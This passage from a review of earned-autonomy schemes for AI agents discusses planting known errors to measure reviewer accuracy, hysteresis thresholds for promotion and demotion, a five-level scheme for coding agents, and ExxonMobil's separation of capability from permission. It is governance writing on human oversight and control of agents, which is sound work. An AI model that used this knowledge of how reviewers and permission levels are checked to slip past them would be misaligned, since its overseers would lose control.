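With a ceiling of 2%, the agent qualifies for promotion after the fourth batch, although only the reviewer has changed. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the reviewer catches 5% of them, dividing the recorded error rate of 1% by 0.05 gives the true rate of 20%, provided the planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones.

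*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an agent needs a person's approval to increase its autonomy but not to reduce it. The arrangement also monitors the reviewers. If they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the agent gets no new unattended work in that area.

Rules with fixed permission levels can make an agent move up and down repeatedly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests waiting periods and hysteresis (different thresholds for promotion and demotion). For example, if promotion requires a correction rate below 4% and demotion a rate above 8%, an agent whose rate varies between 5% and 7% keeps its level. With a single threshold of 6%, it would keep changing level.

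Chance can still cause a demotion. If an agent's true correction rate is 4% and each batch contains 50 outputs, about one batch in 20 will exceed 8%. Larger batches would make this rarer but delay the response to a real decline.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent gains a level when measurements of its work meet set requirements, and loses it automatically if, for example, a new model performs worse.

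Nobody has yet tested whether either scheme settles at suitable levels. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model score the answers. The pilot tested ways to improve answers and to restore their quality when the topic changed, but no agent gained or lost autonomy under the promotion rules.

Khan and Kumar K S have built the part of their system that records evidence, but not yet the part that would grant and withdraw autonomy. They tested it on 45 sessions from one developer and estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, 42.2% had such a check. The proposed requirement for the fourth of the five levels is at least 95%. The prototype counts checks that failed as well as those that passed, so these figures are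 generous as a measure of correct work.

### Keeping permission separate from capability

Earned-autonomy schemes give an agent more freedom mainly because it has performed well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability and permitted autonomy separately. A system's capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can do and limits how much autonomy it could have. An organisation then chooses the permitted level, from A1 to A5, and lowers it if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

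Zheng and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply the scheme to two systems in use there. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole workflows alone (C4), but the company requires supervision (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret field reports. It could act under supervision (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

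Under this scheme, a long run of successes does not by itself raise autonomy. The company would also consider whether it can check results and reverse mistakes. Permission can move in either direction without a new assessment of capability. For example, the data system could drop to A2 if conditions got worse.

Anthropic calls the difference between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy they use a "deployment overhang". Zheng and colleagues consider it legitimate to leave such a gap when mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. A vendor that treats the gap as waste will tend to raise the permission setting each time the model improves, while an organisation that follows Zheng and colleagues may leave it unchanged.

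The two deployments show that a company can apply the framework, but not that it leads to better decisions. Zheng and colleagues report no accident rates, no comparison with other ways of setting permissions, and no measure of whether different reviewers would assign the same level. They leave the evaluation to future work.
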